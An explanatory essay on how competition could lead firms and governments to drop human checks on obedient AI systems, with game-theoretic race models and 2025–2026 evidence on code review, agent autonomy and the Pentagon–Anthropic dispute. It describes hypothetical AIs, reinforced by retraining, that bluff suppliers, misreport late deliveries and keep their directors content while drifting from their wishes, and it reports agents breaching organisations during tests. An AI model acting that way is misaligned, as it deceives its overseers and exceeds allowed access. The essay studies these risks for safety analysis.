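# How Competition Could Turn Obedient AI Systems into Effectively Misaligned Ones

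## What it means for an obedient AI to become effectively misaligned

AI systems are *effectively misaligned* when their combined behaviour no longer serves the parties they work for, or people at large, even if none of them was built with a wrong goal. AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of the work concerns whether a single system has picked up a wrong goal in training, and whether anyone could tell. A smaller body of writing is about what could happen if developers succeed, and firms and governments can buy AI systems that try to do what their owners want. Several writers argue that competition among those firms and governments could be enough to push them to supervise less and hand over more decisions, until the systems that matter most serve nobody's ends.

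### The terms, in one company

A furniture maker might have an AI buy its timber, fittings and foam. The company is the AI's *principal*, the party it acts for. A principal can be a person, a firm or a government. A firm is a complicated principal because its owners, directors and purchasing manager may want different things.

The AI is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what the company wants it to do. This definition, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), deliberately covers only the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano imagines an assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned despite the mistake. Similarly, the purchasing AI could be aligned and still order ash when the company needed oak, or fail to notice that a supplier is close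 to bankruptcy. On Christiano's account, it could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. An aligned AI does try to find out what its principal wants, so it has to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

An AI can also meet the definition while harming people outside the company. If the owners want cheap timber whatever happens to the sawmill, an AI that drives the sawmill out of business is intent-aligned.

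*Oversight* is human review of an AI's decisions, with the power to correct or stop them. At the furniture maker, a manager reads every order above $5,000 before it goes out and can cancel it. Oversight is separate from alignment. A company can watch an AI closely because it does not trust it, or leave an AI unwatched even though it is doing its honest best. Christiano likewise distinguishes alignment, which removes the difference between what the AI and its operator prefer, from measures that only limit the damage such a difference can do, such as locking the AI in a secure box.

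*Autonomy* is how much an AI is permitted or able to do without human approval or help. A company that lets its AI sign contracts of up to $50,000 alone can later withdraw that permission. But if the AI can also rent its own servers and restart itself after a crash, withdrawing permission does less to limit it. The economists Lo and Zhao (2026) focus mainly on ability in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their mathematical model, people have some leverage over AI systems as long as the systems need human help to recover from failures.

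### Three kinds of multipolar world

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) calls a scenario multipolar if it contains several AI-enabled superpowers and unipolar if it contains only one. More loosely, a world is *multipolar* when many actors or AI systems hold power and none dominates. Some multipolar worlds look much more dangerous than others.

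In one case, the AIs are misaligned and coordinate. The purchasing AIs at a dozen furniture makers have each developed a goal of their own, such as getting more computing capacity, and they steer contracts towards one another to achieve it. The companies then effectively face a single opponent. In another case, the AIs are misaligned but do not coordinate, and each pursues its own goal against the rest. A company might exploit that by paying one AI to expose another, though the conflict could also harm human bystanders.

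The remaining possibility is a world of aligned AIs that compete on behalf of rival principals. The furniture makers' AIs all bid for the same oak, and each is loyal to its own employer. This looks like the present economy with more capable staff, so it is not obvious why it would be a threat. If every AI obeys, and no company would order its AI to become disloyal, how could these AIs become misaligned, whether coordinated or not?

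Obedient AIs can produce bad results without any disloyalty. Suppose each company's AI expects a shortage of oak and buys a year's supply in advance. The price doubles, and every company ends up worse off than if none had hoarded. Each AI did what its principal wanted, given what the others were doing. But the directors can still see the bill and tell their AIs to stop, and a trade association or a government can still step in. People have failed to coordinate, but they are still in control. The more serious claim is that competition will make them lose that control too, which would require conditions different from those in this example.

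### Three routes from obedience to effective misalignment

**The instructions change.** The furniture maker tells its AI that it wants cheap, legal timber from suppliers who will still be trading next year. A rival stops reviewing large orders and starts getting its oak two days sooner. The directors care about legal timber as much as before, but they cannot accept the delay, so they raise the threshold for review from $5,000 to $50,000. Some months later they tell the AI to stop sending questions before it signs. The AI obeys each time, though it may well warn them that they will like some of its decisions less. The principal is now asking for something different from what it would ask for without pressure from its rivals.

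Christiano's definition is hard to apply here, as he half expected. He thought "what H wants", where H is the human operator, was even harder to define than "trying". The directors want legal timber, they want to survive the quarter, and they would like every competitor to slow down. An AI that serves the second wish at the expense of the first is following its orders, but whether it is doing what the company wants depends on which of these wishes one counts.

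**The system changes** while its written instructions stay the same. The company, or the developer that supplies the AI, retrains it each month on the record of its deals and reinforces whatever came before a good result. Sometimes that was a bluff to a supplier, or a report to the manager that made a late delivery look better than it was. The retraining strengthens those habits along with the useful ones, and after a year the same instruction produces different conduct. Critch builds this into his stories of automated companies. He writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximising production, but that the true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which the makers of the software had tuned for productive business practices.

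An AI retrained for profit will not necessarily have profit as its goal. Christiano warns against equating a system's incentives with the objective that its training optimised. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not generally try to maximise their number of descendants. Retraining for success could therefore leave the AI's alignment intact or damage it in a direction that nobody predicted, and only experiments on actual systems can show which.

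**The population changes.** On this route, no individual AI has to change. Suppose half the furniture makers use a purchasing AI that pauses to check where timber comes from, and half use one that does not. The companies with the quicker AI save money and open new branches, each of which gets a copy. Some of their competitors switch to it. If the number of copies of the quick AI grows by 10 per cent a year and that of the careful AI by 5 per cent, their shares go from equal to roughly 72 and 28 per cent after twenty years, and 91 and 9 per cent after fifty, even though the careful AI keeps spreading. Each round of growth could also take less than a year. Firms that replace their software every few months could go through twenty rounds in five years.

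Biologists call this *selection*, the process by which variants that spread faster become a larger share of a population. *Fitness* is the rate at which a variant spreads, which for AI means how fast firms and developers copy, deploy or imitate it. A *lineage* is a set of AI systems that share a heritable design or policy, such as one family of models. Lo and Zhao point out that AI lineages already have the properties selection requires. They replicate through deployment and through distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an old one), they vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention. The AI doesn't need to want to reproduce, because the furniture makers copy it for their own reasons. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks based a general argument about selection and AI on this route.

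The remedy differs in each case. If only the instructions have changed, the company can restore the old ones and the AI will act as it used to, but competition discourages the company from doing so. If retraining has altered the system, restoring the old instructions is not enough, and the company has to find the fault and train it out or return to an earlier version. If the population of AIs has shifted, the careful ones still in use are as good as before, so repairing individual systems does not change the overall mix.

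In practice, the routes would probably overlap. A company that has stopped reviewing orders is less likely to notice that retraining has taught its AI to mislead, and if the misleading AI wins contracts, other companies will want a copy. Critch's stories combine all three routes. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, training for business success shapes the software's objectives, and competition eliminates slower methods of production, including human labor. He cares less about which of these happens first than about the pressure behind them, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

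### The argument in outline

In this argument, developers learn to build AIs that try to do what their principals want, and many rival principals acquire them. Human review is expensive and much slower than the AIs, so a principal that reviews less gains an edge, and its competitors must loosen their own checks or lose ground. As AIs take over purchasing and then management and engineering, automated firms come to deal mostly with each other, and production depends less and less on people. Meanwhile, AIs are retrained and replaced in ways that favour whatever wins customers or territory, which may not be what serves the principals. By the time people want to reverse course, they can't, because the systems no longer depend on their approval or labour. Any of these steps could fail. For instance, review may turn out to be inexpensive, or obedient AIs may foresee the problem and help their principals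 agree to slow down.

### Aligned or not, and more or less aligned

Some of the disagreement over this argument comes from how people use the word "aligned". In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used it as a yes-or-no term, calling a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what we want and misaligned if it is not. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, so that one can ask how aligned a system is and whether it is becoming more aligned.

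The two usages lead to different descriptions of the same events. Suppose the furniture maker's directors have told their AI to stop asking questions, and the results please them every quarter. After three years the company is buying from suppliers the directors would never have chosen, under contracts it cannot leave. If alignment comes in degrees, competition caused the AI's alignment to slip a little at a time, and the directors consented to each step. On the yes-or-no usage, whether the AI was aligned depends on what it was trying to do. If it understood that the directors would object to where things were heading, and kept them content while it carried on, then it was misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy is better alignment research. If it did not understand, it was aligned but mistaken. Either way, the yes-or-no usage leaves less room for attributing the danger to competition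 itself, which helps explain why Christiano is more sceptical than Critch about Critch's stories.

The case for treating alignment as a matter of degree rests on scale. Suppose an AI places 10,000 orders a year, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of being faithful to the company's wishes. The chance of a year without an unfaithful order is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, and over five years it falls below 1 per cent. A risk too small to notice in any single decision becomes a near certainty over many, and an economy run by AIs would involve far more than 50,000 decisions. But this calculation counts a trivial lapse, such as ordering the wrong hinges, the same as a ruinous one, and it ignores repair. An AI that is trying to help will look for its own errors and correct them, so being nearly aligned may be a stable condition. How much small shortfalls matter depends on whether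 they accumulate faster than they are corrected, including through oversight.

Lo and Zhao use "aligned" in yet another way. In their model, an aligned AI uses some of its own resources to provide a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one uses all of its resources to replicate itself, and a lineage can be a mixture of the two. They define alignment by conduct and assume nothing about motives. An AI that served its company only because the company paid for its servers would count as aligned under this definition, though Christiano would probably not call it aligned.

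### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, and that people were "creating our own successors". He thought the machines would treat people kindly for as long as the machines depended on them. In *Artificial Life* (1991), Farmer and Belin expected that within fifty to a hundred years organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve away from their initial form. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which unchecked competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything people value.

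The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the idea its best-known names. His "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) describes systems that persist even though everyone inside them hates them, and uses the god Moloch to represent the culprit nobody can find. Two years later he coined "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch considers both ideas forerunners of his own stories, though he finds Moloch's connection to AI less direct.

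## Why competitors remove human checks

In Critch's example of how a company gives up control, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board of directors for "alignment check-ins", where the directors tell it which decisions they like and dislike. The meetings keep the AI closer to the directors' wishes but slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them more and more often. Every board would prefer that all boards kept their check-ins, but they fail to reach such an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. The board has the same reason to cancel the meetings whether or not the AI was ever aligned.

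The check-ins are part of the company's *alignment tax*, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of keeping an AI aligned and overseen. The tax includes the hours directors spend on check-ins, the deals that lapse while the AI waits for an answer, and the profitable actions it drops because someone objects. Whether competition leads companies to remove the checks depends largely on the size of this tax and on who bears the losses when an unsupervised AI makes a mistake.

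### Two boards, one decision

Suppose two rival firms must each decide whether to keep their human checks. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for a firm, including the risk of accidents. The first number in each cell is for the firm in that row.

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm drops checks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

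If a firm's rival keeps its human checks, the firm gets 4 points by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the firm gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. Dropping them is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms drop their checks and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them.

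A fine of more than one point for dropping checks would reverse the choice, and repeating the decision might too. Suppose the firms face the same decision every quarter, and each keeps its checks until the other drops them, after which neither ever restores them. A firm that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, the expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cheating brings no expected net gain when *δ* is at least one half. This works only if each firm can see whether the other still has its checks and no single round settles the whole competition.

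*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Larger shared gains from cooperation raise the 3, smaller gains from cheating lower the 4, better protection for a firm that cooperates alone raises the 1, and a worse outcome when everyone cheats lowers the 2. The fifth factor, trust, doesn't help in the current game because a firm does better by dropping checks whatever its rival does. But if a firm that dropped its checks alone got only 2.5 instead of 4, each firm's best choice would be to do whatever its rival does, and trust could decide the outcome.

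### Growth without a change of mind

Firms without human checks can also take over a market even if no board gives in to pressure, just as the quicker purchasing AI outgrew the careful one. Suppose two firms start at the same size and never reconsider their policies. One keeps its checks and grows 20 per cent a year, while the other has none and grows 30 per cent. After ten years the careful firm is 6.2 times its original size, which its directors may well regard as a success. But the firm without checks is (1.3/1.2)¹⁰ = 2.23 times as large as the careful one and holds 69 per cent of their combined market.

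This leaves out the losses that checks prevent. Suppose that in a fraction *p* of years, the unchecked AI makes a decision so bad that the firm ends the year half the size it would otherwise have been. The firm's long-run logarithmic growth rate is then ln 1.3 − *p* ln 2, against ln 1.2 for the careful firm. The careful firm eventually pulls ahead if *p* is above ln(1.3/1.2)/ln 2, or about 11.5 per cent, which is roughly one bad year in nine.

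That threshold applies to one typical firm over a long period. If there are many unchecked firms and their accidents are independent, the lucky ones grow so large that the group can be expected to outgrow checked firms until 15.4 per cent of years are bad, where 1.3 × (1 − *p*/2) equals 1.2. Rare disasters are an even weaker restraint. An accident that destroys nine-tenths of a firm once in fifty years slows its growth less than the checks would, and about four in five unchecked firms would get through a decade without one. Their directors could reasonably conclude from experience that the checks had been a waste of money.

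Only losses that the unchecked firm itself bears affect this calculation, so harm to outsiders does not slow the firm unless someone makes it pay for the damage. If each accident mostly hurts customers or neighbours and shrinks the firm by only a tenth, the firm can have an accident in three years out of four and still keep up with its careful rival.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar accounting to how fast AI labs do research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In Gan's example, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another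 group's scenario, so neither is an estimate of the real danger. More usefully, Gan attributes roughly 65 per cent of the gap between the two outcomes to the contest to be first, and the rest to the danger that each lab leaves out of its own calculation. Making labs answer for all the danger they cause would therefore help, but the contest would still give them a reason to hurry.

### Races for a large prize

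The slower firm in the growth example loses market share but stays in business. In a race for one large prize, second place may be worth very little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

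Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The expected gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the expected loss, *ε*/*n*, when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, safety stays at its maximum of 1. Below that maximum, safety falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with *μ*, because a team gains little by cutting safety when skill varies widely.

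Better information makes things worse in this model. Putting *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team decides how much precaution to take based on its lead over the second team. If it is only just ahead, it takes almost none. Adding teams usually raises the risk, partly because a close finish becomes more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In that case, only weak teams take few precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

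The finding that more information can make a race more dangerous depends on teams choosing their level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of that research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader will at some point pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

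The model with repeated choices probably describes oversight better, because a board can cancel its check-ins one quarter and restore them the next. But its results are encouraging only if rivals can see what the board has done, and cancelled check-ins are much easier to hide than a new product.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies how unsafe practices spread when developers copy whoever is doing best. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip them and move at a higher speed, *s*, but lose everything with probability *p*. A third type plays safe at first and then copies its opponent's last move.

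If the prize is large and close, two safe developers split it. Two unsafe ones split it sooner, by a factor of *s*, but each loses its winnings with probability *p*, so both do better under mutual safety when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize, so imitation favours safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With a speed advantage of 50 per cent, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, unsafe practices spread even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. With five competitors, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the others.

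When the risk is below 33 per cent, the developers do better on average if they all take it. Removing checks can therefore be sensible for the competitors, but Han and colleagues count only the competitors' own payoffs, and counting harm to the public would lower the level of risk at which precautions are worth having. The pressure to remove checks is weaker when the prize is far off, because ordinary revenue then matters more than speed and the safe strategies do much better.

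In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave like this by having 338 participants play a similar game in pairs. Players who always played unsafe and then won or tied faced a risk of a setback, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The experimenters predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the predictions had failed, so they need a new test.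 In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models that played the same kind of race adopted more extreme policies than people did. This could matter if boards start asking an AI whether to keep their checks.

### Why lost checks are hard to restore

A firm that regrets dropping its checks can't return on its own to the outcome where every firm had them. In the two-firm game, if it restores its checks and its rival doesn't, its payoff falls from 2 points to 1. Restoring them may also have become more expensive since the firm dropped them.

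One reason is speed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which AIs speed up business or war, people can no longer follow events, and it then makes sense to hand more decisions to AIs. Suppose a furniture maker's AI used to place 60 orders a day, and a manager spent five hours reviewing them, at five minutes each. If the AI now places 2,000 orders a day, the same review would take about 21 people working full time, and suppliers' AIs may now make offers that expire in seconds.

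Expertise also disappears. After five years without reviewing orders, the company may have nobody who knows what oak should cost, and any new manager would have to learn the job from the AI's reports. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that, over a longer period, people will have less reason to learn such skills. Dependence on AI makes the problem worse. When an AI runs a power grid, even a short shutdown for inspection could be dangerous, so people may tolerate behaviour they would never have approved in advance.

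Military competition could push leaders to remove more human checks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine commanders who want a human in the loop for major decisions and would like every country to automate less, but who gradually give AIs control over retaliation because they fear a surprise attack. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation might prefer a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.

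These are scenarios rather than measurements. A company could avoid some of the damage by keeping a few buyers who place real orders by hand and by practising running for a week without the AI. But both measures cost money, so they are part of the alignment tax, and a board under pressure may cut them first because doing so causes no immediate harm.

### What could keep the checks in place

Customers may pay enough to cover the alignment tax if they prefer well-supervised AI and can recognise it. Askell and colleagues doubt they can, because buyers can't inspect a complex AI system, just as passengers can't inspect aviation software. Someone buying a table is even less likely to know whether a person reviewed the order for its timber. In the 1960s, when Ford faced growing competition from foreign carmakers, its president was fond of saying that "Safety doesn't sell", as Hendrycks and colleagues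 recount. Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision.

A jury later held Ford liable for deaths and injuries. One famous disaster can't show how often competition overrides safety, and many industries are competitive without being reckless. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. According to Askell and colleagues, the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. This is a serious objection to the idea that competition inevitably removes checks. In the growth example, a law that made the careless firm pay for harm to others could reverse the result.

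Liability works best when someone can trace the harm to its cause and the firm can afford to pay. A company worth $100 million that does $10 billion of damage can lose at most 1 per cent of that amount. Compulsory insurance might fill some of the gap, since an insurer could charge a firm without human checks more before anything goes wrong. But insurers would need to judge the risk, and Askell and colleagues expect even developers and regulators to find AI risks hard to measure. They also point out that companies may move to countries with looser rules.

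AI-assisted oversight could reduce the growth penalty for keeping human checks. A second AI could read every order and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. If it passed on 2 per cent, a person at the furniture maker would check 40 of the 2,000 daily orders, which would take a little over three hours. If this cut the growth penalty from ten percentage points to one, the unchecked firm would hold only 52 per cent of the market after ten years. One bad year in ninety would then be enough to cancel its advantage, so even fairly rare accidents would give firms a reason to keep the checks.

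But the human reviewer now sees only what the second AI passes on. If both AIs come from the same lineage, they may miss the same errors. Competition would also push the company to send fewer orders to a person each year, especially as the number of orders grows. This kind of oversight can become ineffective while staying cheap, so someone has to keep testing the reviewing AI with planted errors.

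Finally, firms might race to the top, with one company's stricter checks becoming the standard that customers or regulators expect of the others. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to switch to safe moves when their opponent had just made one, which offers modest support for this idea. But in Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule.

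Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because a lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could do more to preserve human checks than to slow the race if they let competitors verify that everyone's checks remain in place. Without such verification, a board that wants to keep its check-ins cannot know whether it is the only one still holding them.

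## Whether firms and states are loosening their checks

If competition removes human checks, some firms and governments should already be loosening theirs and citing their rivals as the reason, and those that refuse should be losing ground. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 allows a partial test, though most of it comes from software companies, which adopted AI agents early. It also needs careful interpretation, because people give AI systems more autonomy for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as when a better system needs less supervision or when they get tired of clicking "approve".

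### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has openly named competitors as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised that, whatever other developers did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped it. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the careless developers set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models (those that could replace or greatly speed up a top research team) only in certain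 situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

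The table has no row for a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation that matters most here. In terms of the two-firm game, Anthropic has moved from keeping its checks whatever its rivals do to keeping them if every serious rival visibly does the same. This can be a sensible strategy, since an unconditional promise gives rivals no reason to reciprocate. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise, and each new competitor makes the condition harder to meet.

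Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it changed the pledge because of a forecast. It also took on new duties to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to get its board's approval for any report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but that it wasn't wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains the appendix on competitors.

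### Human review at one software company

The most detailed evidence on everyday code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague traditionally reads before it is merged. The company had almost reached the goal by April 2026, when it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

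The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume suggests that people looked at about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no person looked at grew roughly ninefold. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it did not reflect this change.

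Reviewers seem to have run out of time rather than come to trust AI in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Either competition or ordinary ambition may have led to the executive's target, but the study has no data on the company's rivals.

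The loss of human review may also have done little harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the automated reviewers catch errors as well as people do, this is a case of better systems needing less supervision. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects and barely capture how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may have changed less.

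Code review can weaken even where there is little commercial pressure. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project even got these requests approved faster than its core members. But the evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with no customers to lose, so a shortage of attention can weaken review without competition. Competition would then matter mainly because it discourages firms from hiring more reviewers or slowing down until the existing ones catch up.

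### How much users let coding agents do

Individual users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They were more likely to let the agent work without approval and step in when something went wrong, which is safe as long as they can undo a mistake. Across Anthropic's wider service, Claude classified only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions as irreversible.

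The longest stretches of work by an AI agent without a human, the top 0.1 per cent of turns, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell back somewhat. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, but if better models were the only cause, there should have been a jump with each release. This suggests that users' habits also changed, but it isn't evidence that competition changed them. Users may have learned to trust the tool or given it more ambitious tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so some of that trust was probably justified.

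Approval rates can also exaggerate how much oversight people have given up. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that automated vetting of an agent's actions is safer than asking a person to click "OK" every few steps, because people stop paying attention. He notes that the automated check would still have missed 11 per cent of the cases in Anthropic's test, so neither method is reliable alone. The figures on autonomy come from a company that sells the agent.

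### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can remove a check by refusing to buy from suppliers that insist on it. Anthropic's terms prohibited the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before.

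President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

Anthropic said that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War worried that Claude might refuse an order. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that a refusal mid-operation could cost lives.

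The courts have split. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But the government had made a second designation under another law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that one on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled by 20 November and the exclusion stands for now, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing.

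The dispute removed a supplier's restriction, but it doesn't show that the military took a person out of any decision to use force. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, separately requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording does not require a person to approve each strike, so "any lawful use" leaves more room for autonomy than Anthropic's terms did.

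Competition among suppliers made the restriction easy to remove, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers. Other companies may conclude that safeguards are bad for business. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the court of this in October and also argued that excluding Anthropic would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

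Refusing did not ruin Anthropic. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has assessed, but Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude. On 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that loses a large customer over a restriction may attract other customers because of it.

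### What governments have said about speed

In September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027.

These statements concern how fast a country builds and adopts AI, which it could do quickly while keeping people in charge of important decisions. The two governments have sometimes agreed on limits. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could make a crisis less dangerous, but it does not oblige either country to keep checks that slow it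 down.

### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers also stopped work several times in 2026 when they could have carried on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI later took a two-week pause from the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

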